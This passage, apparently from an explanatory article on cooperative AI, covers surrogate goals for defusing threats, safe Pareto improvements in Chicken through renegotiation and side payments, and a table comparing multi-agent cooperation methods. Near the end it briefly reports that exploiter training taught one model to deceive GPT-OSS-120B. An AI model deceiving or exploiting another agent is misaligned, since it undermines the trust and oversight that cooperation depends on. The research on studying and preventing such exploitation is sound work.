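| Bob's agent gives in | Bob −$500, Alice +$500 | Bob −$500, Alice +$500 |
| It refuses and Alice follows through | Bob −$1,000, Alice −$100 | Bob $0, Alice −$100 |

Alice is as likely as before to get her way, and she loses no more if she fails. If she carries out one threat in ten, the surrogate goal saves Bob an average of $100 per threat. He still loses the market whenever his agent gives in, so a surrogate goal limits the damage from failed threats without discouraging threats.

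The scheme works only if Alice believes that Bob's agent cares about burned money. The agent has a reason not to care, because it may realise that refusing would do Bob no harm. Alice also has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, since both work equally well. Bob could make his agent slightly less likely to give in to threats of advertising, but if Alice didn't know about the surrogate goal, this would make the harmful outcome more likely.

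Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 written scenarios to test whether language models can carry out such an instruction. Just explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked poorly. Training GPT-3.5 on suitable responses worked much better, as did using separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat and respond to the translation. With separate prompts, the model that gives the final answer isn't told that the original threat was harmless.

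The method with separate prompts had the fewest side effects, such as changes in how the model behaves when someone burns money for unrelated reasons. The scenarios tested only the model receiving the threat, not whether a real opponent would switch to a harmless threat.

Another kind of safe Pareto improvement is renegotiation. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), players act through computer programs that can replace a bad combination of moves with one that is better for both. In Chicken, two programs that would both have held could both yield instead. This helps as long as the programs' original choices stay the same. But if renegotiation can turn a crash into mutual yielding, players have less reason to choose programs that yield, which would make a crash more likely against a program that doesn't renegotiate.

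### Playing Chicken on paper

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a way to avoid the crash while keeping its deterrent effect. Each driver writes "hold" or "yield" on paper. They commit to both yielding on the road whatever they wrote, then make payments that give each driver the payoff the written moves would have produced in the original game.

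Two actual yields are worth 6 points in total. The written moves often call for less than that, so the drivers pay the difference to an outsider, who buys the right to it in advance. For the original Chicken table, the scheme works as follows:

| Written moves | Original payoffs | Paid to outsider | Payoffs including the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 3, 3 | 0 | 3.25, 3.25 |
| One holds | 4, 1 | 1 | 4.25, 1.25 |
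| Both hold | −6, −6 | 18 | −5.75, −5.75 |

If each driver holds one time in eight, as in the mixed equilibrium, the outsider expects to receive 14/64 × 1 + 1/64 × 18 = 0.5 points. A buyer who pays this much gives each driver 0.25 points, whatever they write. This raises every payoff by the same amount, so the drivers' incentives don't change. Each driver now expects 3 points instead of 2.75, and no cars collide.

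Payments between the drivers alone could not achieve this. Mutual yielding already produces the largest total, so its payoffs must stay at 3 each. To preserve the incentives, any change must scale the gaps between 3 and each driver's other payoffs. Shrinking those gaps would raise the 1 and the −6 but lower the 4.

The scheme depends on demanding conditions. The drivers must be able to make binding commitments, and losing 9 points in payments must hurt each of them as much as the crash would. No payment could hurt as much as a nuclear war. A buyer who collects 18 points when both hold also has a reason to provoke them, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the buyer can't influence play. They also assume that players treat the paper game exactly like the original, but language models may not, since changes in wording can alter their moves.

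Finally, there may be several safe Pareto improvements, and the players have to agree on one. In simulations with random games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments between players made improvements much more common but harder to choose between. If the players can't agree, the result is less serious than in ordinary bargaining over Chicken, because they are left with the original game instead of a crash.

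### Copies, strangers and exploiters

A useful method should let agents cooperate with copies and with unfamiliar partners, and protect them from exploitation. The methods compare as follows:

| | With copies | With strangers | With exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperates in most runs | Cooperates, but takes the larger share from a prosocial agent | Loses little in Trust-and-Split |
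| Programmed reciprocity | Cooperates | Needs a shared idea of cooperation | Punishes until cheating doesn't pay |
| Varied partners | Cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Adapts to unlabelled fixed strategies | Usually defects if the partner doesn't reciprocate |
| HOP | Nearly optimal in Snowdrift | Usually adapts better than other methods | Does the free-riders' work |
| Contracts | Secure cooperation if both sign | Same | No protection from those who won't sign |
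| Surrogate goals | Limit harm from threats | Need to be credible | Threats still succeed, but failed ones do less harm |

The evidence is weakest on whether agents cooperate with others trained separately. Piche and colleagues always paired Advantage Alignment agents from the same training run. Duque and colleagues matched agents from ten training runs of each method against agents from ten runs of every other method in a coin-collecting game, where their agents cooperated with one another. But the games in both studies treat the two players alike, at least on average, so the outcome with the largest total payoff also splits it equally. The agents therefore never faced the dispute over fairness that made separately trained agents fail in Bach or Stravinsky.

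In a more demanding test, Piche and colleagues froze their Advantage Alignment agents and trained new models ("exploiters") to earn as much as possible from them. In Trust-and-Split, the exploiters learned to cooperate, whereas the same kind of training had taught a model to deceive GPT-OSS-120B. In Chicken, an exploiter that always holds would be harder to discourage, because an agent that retaliated would get −6 a round instead of 1 until the exploiter learned to yield.
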